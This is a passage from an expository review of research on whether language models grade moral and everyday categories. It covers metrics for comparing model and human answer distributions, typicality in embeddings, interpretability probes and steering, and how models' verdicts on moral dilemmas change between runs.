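TVD treats options as unordered, which wastes information from a rating scale. If everyone rates an act 4 out of 7, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 7 both have a TVD of 1. *Earth mover's distance* (EMD) distinguishes them by measuring how far the answers would have to move along the scale:

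EMD = Σ | F(k) − G(k) |

*F(k)* and *G(k)* are the shares of human and model answers at or below point *k*. The two models score 1 and 3. EMD also detects an error that comparing averages would miss. If half of the people answer 1 and half answer 7, a model that always answers 4 matches their average but has an EMD of 3. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a competition to predict annotators' disagreements, used EMD for ordered scales and Manhattan distance, which is twice the TVD, for unordered labels.

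### Why the majority label hides collapse

Many studies score a model by how often it picks the verdict that most people gave. Suppose 55% of people call the mother's act wrong. If researchers take each model's most probable answer, a model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.999 both score 100%. If they sample answers instead, the collapsed model scores nearly 100% and the model that matches people scores 55%. Comparing models with individual people also favours the collapsed model. A model that always says "wrong" agrees with a randomly chosen person 55% of the time, while one whose answers split as people's do agrees 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²).

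Taubenfeld and colleagues say that a model must lean the same way as the majority to match people's distribution, but that this is not enough. Calibration measures that treat the majority label as the truth have a related fault. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that these measures penalise a classifier that exactly reproduces the share of people who chose each label.

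The difference between the human and model shares exposes collapse. If a share *c* of people give the majority verdict, a model that always gives that verdict differs from the human share by 1 − *c*, and a model that always splits evenly differs by *c* − 0.5. The table also shows the average difference that chance alone would produce if the model matched people perfectly, with 32 answers from each.

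| Consensus | Always the majority verdict | Always an even split | Perfect match, 32 answers each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Thirty-two is about the average in Russo and colleagues' data, which has 51,776 human judgments of 1,618 dilemmas and as many answers from each model. The usual approximation for the chance miss is:

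average miss ≈ 0.80 × √(2c(1 − c) / n)

At a consensus of 0.55 and *n* = 32, this gives 0.10, so a miss of that size on a divided case is no evidence of a fault. An average miss of 0.45 over many such cases is strong evidence of collapse.

A small average miss on divided cases does not prove that a model grades them. A model that tossed a coin for every case would miss by about 0.11 at a consensus of 0.55 once sampling noise is included, barely worse than a perfect match. It would do badly only on the clear cases, where it would miss by 0.45. Averaging over all cases, on the other hand, can hide a collapsed model's errors on the divided ones. In a set of 80 cases at a consensus of 0.95 and 20 at 0.55, always giving the majority verdict yields an average miss of 0.13, while always splitting evenly yields 0.37. The collapsed model looks much better because most of the cases are easy, so researchers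 should report the misses separately for each level of consensus.

The baselines change when there are more options. On the opinion questions that Meister and colleagues used, the average TVD was 0.36 for an even spread over the options and 0.71 for putting everything on the most popular answer. Thirty draws from the true human distribution had a TVD of about 0.12.

Small human samples also make people look more united than they are. Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten people judge each scenario. If a population splits evenly, the larger side in a random group of ten still averages 62% of the group.

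Researchers can estimate the noise in human ratings by splitting the sample. When Dillion and colleagues did so at random, the two halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points on the nine-point scale, so we shouldn't expect a model to match people much more closely than that. Researchers can also use a significance test, such as the one in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025), to check whether the model's and people's answers could have come from one distribution. With enough answers, though, the test will detect gaps too small to matter.

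### One model against a crowd

Comparing one model with many people may be unfair. In the kidney study, each person's answers varied much less than the group's did. A model that calls the mother's act wrong in 17 of 20 runs would be about as consistent as individuals were on the most divisive pair.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object more generally to treating people's verdicts as the standard. They surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence and found that 52 compared models' judgments with a reference answer. They argue that reasonable people disagree on hard moral questions, and that we expect one another to give verdicts within a reasonable range, offer adequate reasons, treat similar cases consistently, and make only reasonable mistakes, rather than hold the average view. A model that matched the split in people's verdicts by answering at random would fail on consistency,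 because two mothers with the same story could get opposite answers.

Taubenfeld and colleagues reply that a model's situation differs from a single person's. If one model advises millions of people and always takes the same side of a question that divides them, it pushes them all in the same direction. The researchers don't conclude that an assistant should draw its advice at random from public opinion, and they call the comparison a diagnostic, not a target. This seems right, but it only partly answers the fairness objection. It is a good reason to measure collapse, but it doesn't show that a steady verdict is a mistake. An assistant could keep to one view of the mother and also tell the user that many people would disagree, which it can't do when it is forced to give only a verdict.

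The right comparison therefore depends on the use. Someone who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents should compare its answers with the crowd's, using TVD or EMD, and can ask the model to state a distribution if only the percentages matter. If the model has to imitate particular people, even a good predictor can be expected to narrow the spread of answers somewhat. If 70% of people with a certain background would call the mother's act wrong, the best guess for each person in that group is "wrong", so the guesses are unanimous. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that predictors trained on survey answers also narrowed the spread, so a loss of variety is not always specific to language models.

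An assistant that gives moral advice is better judged by Snoswell and colleagues' criteria than by how well it matches the crowd, with an added check on whether it mentions serious disagreement. A system that sorts content needs to score doubtful cases between the clear ones, so rank correlation is useful, but only alongside a check that the scores do not bunch at the ends. For testing whether a model itself treats "wrong" as a graded category, the closest human comparison is one person answering the same question again. The researcher should vary the wording, measure the entropy within each version, and see whether it rises as human consensus falls.

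## Typicality of everyday categories in language models

A model that calls the mother's act wrong in every run may have trouble grading moral cases in particular, or it may not grade categories at all. Everyday categories such as birds, fruit and furniture help to separate these explanations, because psychologists have measured how people grade them and hardly anyone has principles about what belongs in them. If a model does not treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin is, there is little reason to expect it to grade "wrong".

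### Early tests with sentence probabilities

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, turned the 565 items on Rosch's lists into sentences such as "A robin is a bird". They compared the log probability that a model gave to "bird" after "A robin is a" with the log probability it gave to "bird" after "A penguin is a". The scored word is the same for every bird, so the result depends less on how common each bird's name is.

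The models were released between 2018 and 2020 and were of two kinds. *Causal* models, such as GPT-2, predict the next word from the words before it, as the models behind today's chatbots do. *Masked* models, such as BERT, fill in a blank from the words on both sides. The models' rank correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41, and larger models generally did better. However, a program that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did about as well as some of the smaller models, so part of the correlation may come from familiar phrases. The models' scores also differed less between typical and atypical items than people's ratings did.

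In another experiment, Misra and colleagues tested whether models, like people, generalise more readily from typical examples. Someone who hears that robins have a certain property is more likely to believe that all birds have it than someone who hears the same about penguins. The researchers gave models sentences with invented properties, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". Models tend to repeat phrases they have just read, so the researchers estimated that tendency separately and subtracted it. The remaining scores correlated with typicality at between 0.27 and 0.45. Two years later, in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), GPT-4 justified its judgment of a similar argument by pointing out that robins are more representative of the typical bird.

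Each of those correlations came from one network, which is a little like testing one person. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) made 50 variants of each model by switching off a different random tenth of its neurons. Typicality still predicted the probabilities, though the single networks had tended to exaggerate the effect. In BERT, the effect was stronger for categories whose members appear often in the training text, with a correlation of 0.70 across the ten categories. The correlation rose to 0.98 when the researchers left out tools and toys, but they did so after seeing that these two categories did not fit.

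Roberts and colleagues also measured how much the variants disagreed with one another. Variants of the masked models disagreed more about untypical items, while variants of the causal models disagreed more about typical ones. The researchers suspect that the causal result arises because people rarely write anything as obvious as "a sparrow is a bird", but they could not check because GPT-2's training data is not public. Whatever the reason, variation in a model's probabilities does not always mean that the case is unclear.

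### Typicality in word embeddings

In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025, since revised), Shani, Soffer and colleagues looked for typicality in the embeddings of more than 40 language models. An *embedding* is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word. The researchers used 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from two studies by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They took embeddings from the input layer, where a word has the same numbers in every context, and from each later layer after the model had read a sentence such as "This is a robin."

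They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. They compared the groups with the categories using *adjusted mutual information*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. At the layer where each model did best, the score was about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. For the input layer, the paper gives an average of about 0.45, but an appendix that lists many of the models separately for each data set has no input-layer score above 0.3.

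To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues calculated the *cosine similarity* between the embedding of an item and that of its category name:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If embeddings reflect typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. These are some of the rank correlations with human ratings, all from the input layer:

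| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Most of the causal models scored below 0.2. The 0.38 that Shani and colleagues highlight for BERT comes from the smallest data set, and BERT scored lower on the other two. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed embedding, scored higher than every causal model on all three data sets.

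Shani and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which the layer that best separates the categories preserves typicality less well than the input layer. The drop is clearest in the models with the strongest initial correlations. On Rosch's 1975 ratings, BERT-large fell from 0.28 to 0.15 and the CLIP encoder from 0.32 to 0.06. The pattern is much less regular across all the models. The paper gives figures for both layers of 30 models, and on the 1975 ratings the correlation fell in 15 of them and rose in 13. On the 48 items from 1973, it fell in 21.

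### The compression argument

Shani and colleagues explain the weak correlations by arguing that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They give every way of grouping the items a score, *L*:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

*I(X; C)* is the number of bits that an item's group supplies about which item it is. With four birds and four fruits, identifying one of the eight items takes 3 bits, or 2 bits if its group is known, so the grouping supplies 1 bit. A single group of eight would supply 0 bits, and robins and plums would both be far from its centre. Eight groups of one would put every item at its group's centre but supply the full 3 bits. A low *L* indicates a good compromise between these extremes, and *β* sets the weight given to distance. With *β* at 1, the groups that k-means found in the embeddings had a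 lower *L* than the human categories at every number of groups the researchers tried.

This comparison favours the models. The distances are measured between embeddings, and k-means groups items to make the squares of such distances small. People didn't use embeddings to form the category "fruit", so it would be surprising if their categories scored as well. The result does suggest that human categories don't follow the natural divisions of the embedding space. It is weaker evidence about whether models have lost typicality, because *L* doesn't include typicality ratings.

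### Other ways to measure the same thing

A network may still contain the information when cosine similarity is low. Starr, Winship and van Schijndel (2026) note in *Approximating Cognitive Representations Using Space* that a few dimensions of a model's embeddings can dominate measures of similarity. Suppose the embedding of "bird" is (100, 1, 0), that of "robin" is (20, 1, 0) and that of "penguin" is (100, 0, 1), and only the last two numbers relate to being a bird. On those two numbers, "robin" matches "bird" exactly, while "penguin" does not match it at all. Yet the cosine similarity to "bird" is 0.9992 for "robin" and 0.9999 for "penguin", because the large first number outweighs the others.

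It is also not certain which similarity Shani and colleagues measured. The main text describes similarity between an item and its category name, but the captions to the detailed results describe similarity between an item and the centre of its cluster. These two measures could rank the same birds differently.

Words with several meanings cause another problem. "Orange" is a fruit, a colour and a company, and a single embedding has to cover all three. Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, collected Wikipedia sentences containing each word and roughly separated its meanings by clustering BERT's embeddings. They then compared each item with its category using the closest pair of meanings. This raised the average correlation with ratings from young British adults from 0.43 to 0.47, and with Rosch's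 ratings from 0.30 to 0.39. (Shani and colleagues doubt that multiple meanings explain their own result, since most of their words have only one or two.) The method worked best at the tenth of BERT's twelve layers, so information about typicality does not steadily decline from layer to layer.

Renner and colleagues also found that the British ratings correlated with Rosch's at only 0.57 to 0.66 on the items they shared, though the two studies were thirty years apart and used different procedures. A score of 0.47 is fairly good for a model compared with that level of agreement between people, but 0.15 is still poor.

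Starr and colleagues found closer agreement between people. They asked 25 people to drag words on a screen so that more typical members of a category were nearer to its name. The distances correlated at 0.78 with the ratings Rosch had published half a century earlier. Embeddings from GloVe, another method that gives each word one fixed embedding, correlated only weakly with Rosch's ratings, and those from the final layers of BERT and GPT-2 did not correlate strongly with either set of human data. Cosine similarity had a moderate negative correlation with people's behaviour. Starr and colleagues think they found less agreement between models and people than Misra and colleagues did because they compared embeddings, whereas the earlier study used the probabilities a model produces.

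Probabilities are also a limited measure of typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models assigned a higher probability to a sentence about a more typical kind of thing than to one about a less typical kind, for example a glass tumbler and a shot glass as kinds of *bicchiere* (Italian for a drinking glass). Models did worse when the two kinds came to people's minds about equally easily.

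### Asking for a rating

Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the companies do not release their embeddings. But anyone can ask such a model for typicality ratings, as Rosch asked her students. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated typicality in eight everyday categories. Its ratings agreed strongly with human ratings in English and French, but not in all five languages tested. However, Rosch's ratings have been in print since 1975, so a model may have been trained on them.

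In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave more recent models a closely related task. The models rated how similar two things are, for every pair of 67 objects, and their answers were compared with those of eight people. For pairs from the same broad category, such as a cow and a goat, the rank correlation with people's average ratings was 0.86 for both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For pairs from different categories, such as a cow and a phone, it was 0.63 and 0.61, respectively. The models rated most of these pairs as almost entirely unrelated, while people saw connections the models missed, for instance between an eye and most animals.

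Shani and colleagues also tested four of the open models in this study, or close relatives of them: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 and Mistral 7B. The cosine similarities between these models' embeddings correlated with Rosch's 1975 typicality ratings at between 0.09 and 0.15. When Ogg and colleagues asked the models to rate the similarity of pairs from the same category, their answers correlated with people's at between 0.48 and 0.69. Similarity between two animals is not the same as typicality, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that these models can give graded answers that the similarity of their embeddings does not reveal. So if a current model reduces the case of the mother and the phone to yes or no, a general inability to grade is unlikely to be the reason.

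The models' ratings varied far less than people's. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 24 times, usually with a different invented name for the participant, and measured agreement between runs with the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when all raters give identical answers. It was about 0.95 for GPT-5-mini and at least that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.49 for the eight people. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, changing the temperature changed the runs' consistency but hardly affected how well their average matched people's. A model can thus give sensible, graded ratings to different pairs, such as a goat and a cow, but give each pair almost the same rating every time, so repeated sampling would show little variation.

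Graded ratings can also be too extreme. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared human and model ratings of how concrete a word's meaning is. People gave "bicycle" an average of 6.81 and "bid" 3.42. GPT-4o gave them 7 and 2.96, while a much smaller model rated both near the middle, at 4.73 and 4.50. Two words are little evidence, but they show that a model can rank words in the same order as people and still rate them closer to the ends of the scale.

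Nearly all of these tests concern typicality, which is different from membership. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird but clearly a bird. A harder test is whether models also grade membership. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) used questions such as whether a fake concert is still a concert. In one version, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert to get round a venue's ban on rallies, but it hires a real band and the audience enjoys the music. These details incline people to say it was a concert. The models could extend their judgments to new adjective-noun combinations, but they did not reproduce the full spread of human answers.

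## How moral categories are represented inside models

The embeddings of many models only weakly reflect typicality in everyday categories, even though some of the same models give graded ratings when asked. Among the teams that have looked inside models for moral categories, one found that models preserve them poorly, while three found a good deal of moral structure. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies compared different things.

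### Human moral vectors

Li, Teng and Wang (2026) ran the most direct test in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*. They used Social Chemistry 101, a public collection of short rules about everyday behaviour that crowdworkers had labelled with moral judgments. Drawing on prototype theory, they turned these labels into about 251,000 *moral vectors*, lists of numbers that represent human moral judgments. They then examined the internal representations of 23 models to see whether these kept opposed moral categories apart and preserved differences in typicality within each category.

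An invented example shows how a network could fail either test. It has four cases: a mother who reads her son's messages to blackmail him, one who reads them because he has stopped eating, one who knocks on her son's door, and a stranger who steals a wallet. The table gives the similarity of some pairs, from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite), first in a set of human vectors and then in two networks.

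| Pair of acts | Human vectors | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail and stealing a wallet | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Blackmail and reading the messages out of worry | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Blackmail and knocking on the door | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Network A groups the acts by topic, with all the stories about the mother close together, so it fails to separate opposed moral categories. Network B separates wrong acts from innocent ones, but it places the worried mother as close to the blackmailer as it places the thief, so it fails to represent degrees of wrongness.

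Li and colleagues first reported that current models fail to represent either the distinction between opposed categories or the finer differences in typicality within them. Their follow-up, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026), reports slightly more cautiously that models often failed to do so. In both papers, larger models and models with more safety training had the same deficits.

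Li and colleagues call this "moral indifference" and attribute it to models compressing distinct moral concepts into uniform probability distributions. Shani and colleagues also blame compression for the weak typicality they found in everyday categories. "Indifference" here refers to how a network's internal numbers are arranged, not to careless answers, and a model with this deficit can still call blackmail wrong every time.

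The result is also less direct evidence about borderline cases than it may appear, because a wrong can be less typical without being borderline. Murder may be a more typical wrong than jumping a queue, yet most people would call both wrong. A network that had lost this difference might still place the worried mother between the clear cases, and a network that ranked wrongs by how typical they are could still have no middle region between wrong and not wrong.

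### Changing the representation instead of the answers

Li and colleagues also tried to repair the deficit. In the first paper they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for breaking activations into parts that people can interpret. A single number in a network's activations usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

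h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here *h* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *fᵢ* is how active that feature is. For any one text, nearly all the *fᵢ* are zero. If the training goes well, many features have a recognisable meaning. The story of the mother and the phone, for example, might then activate one feature for privacy and another for illness.

Li and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They selected features that each had a single moral meaning, then changed the relations among these features to match the human vectors. The altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, a separate benchmark of adversarial prompts.

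The second paper contains a better-controlled experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained models on the same 251,334 human annotations in two ways. The ordinary method trained the models' responses to match people's judgments. The alternative, *representational similarity optimization*, adjusted the models' internal representations to match the way human judgments categorise acts, without training any response directly.

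Ordinary training taught the models the intended judgments but left their internal categories largely unchanged. It also made the models more vulnerable to prompts that recast a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Training the representations improved explicit judgments less, but it made models of different sizes consistently more robust on several benchmarks.

Both methods used the same annotations, so better data can't explain the difference. Some of it might be a side effect of ordinary training, since teaching a model new answers can disturb its existing safety training. That would explain why ordinary training made the models more vulnerable, but not why the alternative made them less vulnerable.

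Li and colleagues think the result supports the view that categories organised around prototypes help people, and could help models, recognise familiar harms in new forms. This is plausible, but robustness could also improve without gradation if training only pulled harmful and harmless acts further apart, as in network B. To isolate the effect of gradation, researchers could compare a model trained on the full human vectors with one trained on vectors that separate the opposed categories but treat all members of a category alike.

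### Directions for different moral concerns

Other studies test whether a model distinguishes kinds of moral concern. They mostly use *Moral Foundations Theory*, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Under this theory, the phone case might involve care for the boy, the mother's authority over him and his liberty.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 open models, seven that had only been through pre-training and the post-trained version of each. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios per foundation. For care, they averaged the activations over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over other scenarios. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and any new text can be scored by how far its activations lie along it:

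score = v · h

Here *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the new text's activations. Yu and colleagues scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven pre-trained models, matching posts scored higher than comparison posts on each of the five directions, though the separation was modest. It was measured partly by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen matching post scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post. Every AUC was above 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

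Yu and colleagues also used the earth mover's distance, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This ratio ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If the two groups of scores formed bell curves of equal width, a ratio of 0.71 would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.69. The researchers took each figure from the layer that separated the posts best, which makes the results look somewhat better than those of a typical layer.

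To test whether the directions affect a model's answers, the researchers added a multiple of each one to the activations while the model filled in a questionnaire about moral values. This is called *steering*. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved steadily up when they added the direction and down when they subtracted it.

Sparse autoencoders showed more detail. In the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the features closest to the care direction fell into groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering with the ten closest features usually worked at least as well as steering with the whole direction.

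Yu and colleagues argue that these results favour theories with several moral foundations over the dyadic theory, in which all moral judgments depend on perceived harm. The evidence for that is weaker, because posts about disobedience and suffering use different words, and a network could separate them by topic. People could also judge both by a single template of harm and still write about them differently.

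### Six probes and fifteen kinds of dilemma

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* looked for directions by training probes on activations. Each probe had to tell sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences of similar length and structure. It used the same logistic curve as the threshold model:

P(moral) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

The probe learns *w*, a weight for each activation, and *b*, which sets the threshold. In the smallest of the three models studied, it learned 2,049 numbers from 64 sentences. A probe with that many adjustable numbers can fit almost any training sentences, so only its accuracy on new ones is informative. Probes on the untrained network scored 51%, about chance. After the network had been trained on ordinary text for 5,000 steps, probes on it scored 97%.

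The weights *w* also form a direction, and the angles between directions show how the foundations relate to one another. The average cosine similarity between the six directions would be close to 1 if the network had a single detector for "this is about morality", and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. It was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes of non-moral properties such as tense and topic, so the foundations are distinct but share something. The shared part may not be specifically moral, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and no control set of emotional but non-moral sentences ruled this out.

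The same study then examined dilemmas, which are closer to borderline cases, using 20 scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that set care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The study trained another probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from neutral text.

About 12% of a dilemma probe's direction (measured as a share of its squared length) lay in the plane formed by its two foundations, compared with about 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations. Within the plane, the two foundations contributed almost equally, 49% to 51% on average. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself and has not yet resolved it into a judgment.

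If that is right, the network has something like a borderline case at this stage, before any verdict. But the same measurement could arise without one. The probe only had to distinguish the nurse's story from neutral text, and the story mentions both suffering and a broken rule, so the probe could detect both subjects even if the network already firmly favoured the nurse. The probe's direction also summarises many scenarios. If the network firmly favoured care in half of them and authority in the other half, the two foundations could balance on average even though no single case was borderline.

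The remaining 88% of the direction is also hard to interpret. Part of it may represent tension between the foundations, but the dilemmas were written as short stories, while the probes for single foundations were trained on plain statements. When the analysis kept only the part of each direction that the six foundation directions could account for, the dilemmas no longer formed a separate group, so much of the remaining 88% probably reflects the style of the text.

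### Judging a theft and a rude remark

The studies above mostly concern what a text is about. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) instead traced the judgment itself, to test whether moral judgments use parts of the network that other judgments do not. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting a crying child and mocking a crying child. Other pairs differed by a nonmoral standard. For example, forgetting to inspect a tent before a trip is unwise, and avoiding the host at a party is impolite. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 on which the raters largely agreed.

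One study tested 14 open models with phrases ending in "is morally" or just "is". The score was the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "right", minus that of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". To find which parts of a model affected the score, the researchers ran it on the morally worse of two phrases, but replaced the output of one *attention head*, a part of the network that brings in information from earlier tokens, with that head's output from the better one. If the score rose, that head contributed to the judgment.

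Researchers had already chosen ten heads in each model that seemed particularly important for moral phrases. On the new pairs, these heads contributed the same share to moral judgments as to judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence, with a ratio of 1.00 between the two. Disabling them removed about 23% of the model's preference for the better phrase in moral pairs and 28% in the others. When the prompt did not contain "morally", the heads were just as involved in pairs that did not judge conduct but described something good or bad happening to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

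When prompted to complete "is a matter of" after a phrase, the models nevertheless gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. Liga and colleagues also tested pairs such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which they classed as a moral matter, and driving off without fastening your own, which they classed as a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the activations for other pairs identified the moral version in 90% of comparisons. In eight models, the researchers also removed the direction associated with moral words. This weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% in seven of them, and affected other judgments less or not at all.

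These models seem to produce moral judgments mainly through a general pathway for good and bad, with a small contribution from information about morality. This may be a problem in the phone case, because the boy's refusal to eat is bad for him whoever is to blame, and the pathway may respond to that as well as to what his mother did. Her act could then get a low score even if the network did not specifically represent whether it was wrong.

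The same study gives a reason for caution about sparse autoencoders. In the 14 feature dictionaries it examined, the features that best separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally". When the phrase ended in "is morally", they were almost as active for a harvest after steady rain as for a real moral case. Without that ending, they were barely active even for real moral cases. The dictionaries also captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair. An autoencoder can therefore describe each text fairly well and still miss the difference that decides the judgment. Anyone who picks out moral features by comparing moral text with other text has to check for the same problem.

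### Do the results conflict?

The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What it compared | Tests opposed categories? | Tests typicality? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Human judgments with the layout of the network's representations | Yes | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Text about one foundation with other text | No | No |
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | Text about one or two foundations with neutral text | No | No |
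| Liga and colleagues | Better and worse versions of the same phrase | Yes | No |

A network can distinguish care from authority without distinguishing kindness from cruelty, because kindness and cruelty both concern care. The results on moral foundations are therefore compatible with those of Li and colleagues.

Liga and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a failure to represent opposed categories. Besides their own pairs, they used 400 scenarios, half acceptable and half unacceptable, from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral test cases. Every model tended to score the acceptable ones higher, and across three prompts the median AUC was between 0.89 and 0.93. The models clearly represented this distinction and used it, since disabling the ten chosen heads removed more than a third of the difference in scores, while disabling ten random heads removed at most 3%.

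In the second experiment by Li and colleagues, ordinary training taught models to give the intended judgments without much changing their internal categories. But a network cannot reliably give different answers to two acts unless its activations for them differ somewhere. The failure that Li and colleagues found must therefore lie in how the activations are arranged overall, rather than in missing information.

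A small difference between a model's representations of two texts can be easy for a probe to read yet hardly affect how the texts are arranged by similarity. A few large numbers can dominate a measure of overall similarity, as happens with the embeddings of everyday words. If those numbers reflect a text's topic, the measure will too, but a probe can give them no weight and read the smaller numbers that reflect wrongness.

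*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that probes of one model's activations could identify text about each moral foundation almost perfectly. But when an algorithm sorted the same model's activations into groups without seeing the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. The best adjusted mutual information was 0.03, barely above chance. Taken alone, the two results would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model organises moral content by foundation.

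The overall arrangement of a model's representations may still matter in practice. A probe is trained to find the most useful direction, but a model's response to a harmful request in an unfamiliar form depends on similarities already present in the network. If these mostly reflect topic and style, the request may be represented as more like harmless text. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that changing the arrangement improved robustness.

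None of the other studies tested the finding about typicality, so it rests on one team's work and one collection of human judgments. A different measure of similarity might give a different result, as it did for everyday categories.

These studies also do not directly test whether a network places borderline cases between clear ones. Researchers could train a probe on acts that nearly everyone agrees are wrong or not wrong, apply it to acts people disagree about, and check whether its score rises with the share of people who say "wrong". A middling score for the phone case alone would be weak evidence that the network treats it as borderline, because probes produce a continuous score for any text and may give one near the middle when the text is unlike their training examples.

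Probes trained on plain statements about a moral foundation still scored the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 90% of the dilemma pairs. But the cutoff between yes and no was different for the dilemmas, so the threshold the probes had learned no longer worked. For authority and loyalty, their yes-or-no classifications were close to chance.

Even a graded score that passed this test might not affect the verdict. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found in *Decoded but Unused* that probes could read the moral framing of an event in a pre-trained network, but that the framing affected the network's judgment only after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. A network could likewise hold a graded representation of the phone case and not use it when asked whether the mother was wrong.

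## What models do when they must give a verdict

If a model must answer "wrong" or "not wrong", any uncertainty about the case of the mother and the phone can show only as a change in its answer between runs or when someone rewords the question. If the model grades moral cases as people do, its answer should change often on cases that divide people and rarely on clear ones. Since 2023, researchers have tested this with purpose-written scenarios, driverless-car dilemmas and stories from Reddit.

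### Ambiguous scenarios in 2023 and since

Scherrer and colleagues wrote a set of scenarios called MoralChoice, each with a short description and two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate into them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

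Most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, which is consistent with judging cases by degree. But some models were uncertain even in clear scenarios, sometimes because their answers depended on the wording. Others had firm preferences in ambiguous scenarios, and GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 largely shared these preferences.

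It is hard to say whether those firm preferences were a fault, because the "high-ambiguity" label covers the whole group of scenarios and does not measure how people divide on each one. If 85% of people would refuse to help the dying mother, a model that nearly always refuses would not differ much from them.

More recent models give firmer verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models and collected 60 answers per scenario from each. In each scenario, one of the two actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill", and 19 of the models had a median probability below 0.5 of choosing that action. The medians for models from 2023 tended to be near 0.5. At most companies, newer models kept to the rules more than older ones, often with a median below 0.25. The newest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet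 4.5, date from 2025, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued.

Some of the earlier models' uncertainty came from sensitivity to wording, which can also produce scores near 0.5. If newer models are less sensitive to wording, some of their apparent loss of gradation is a reduction in noise.

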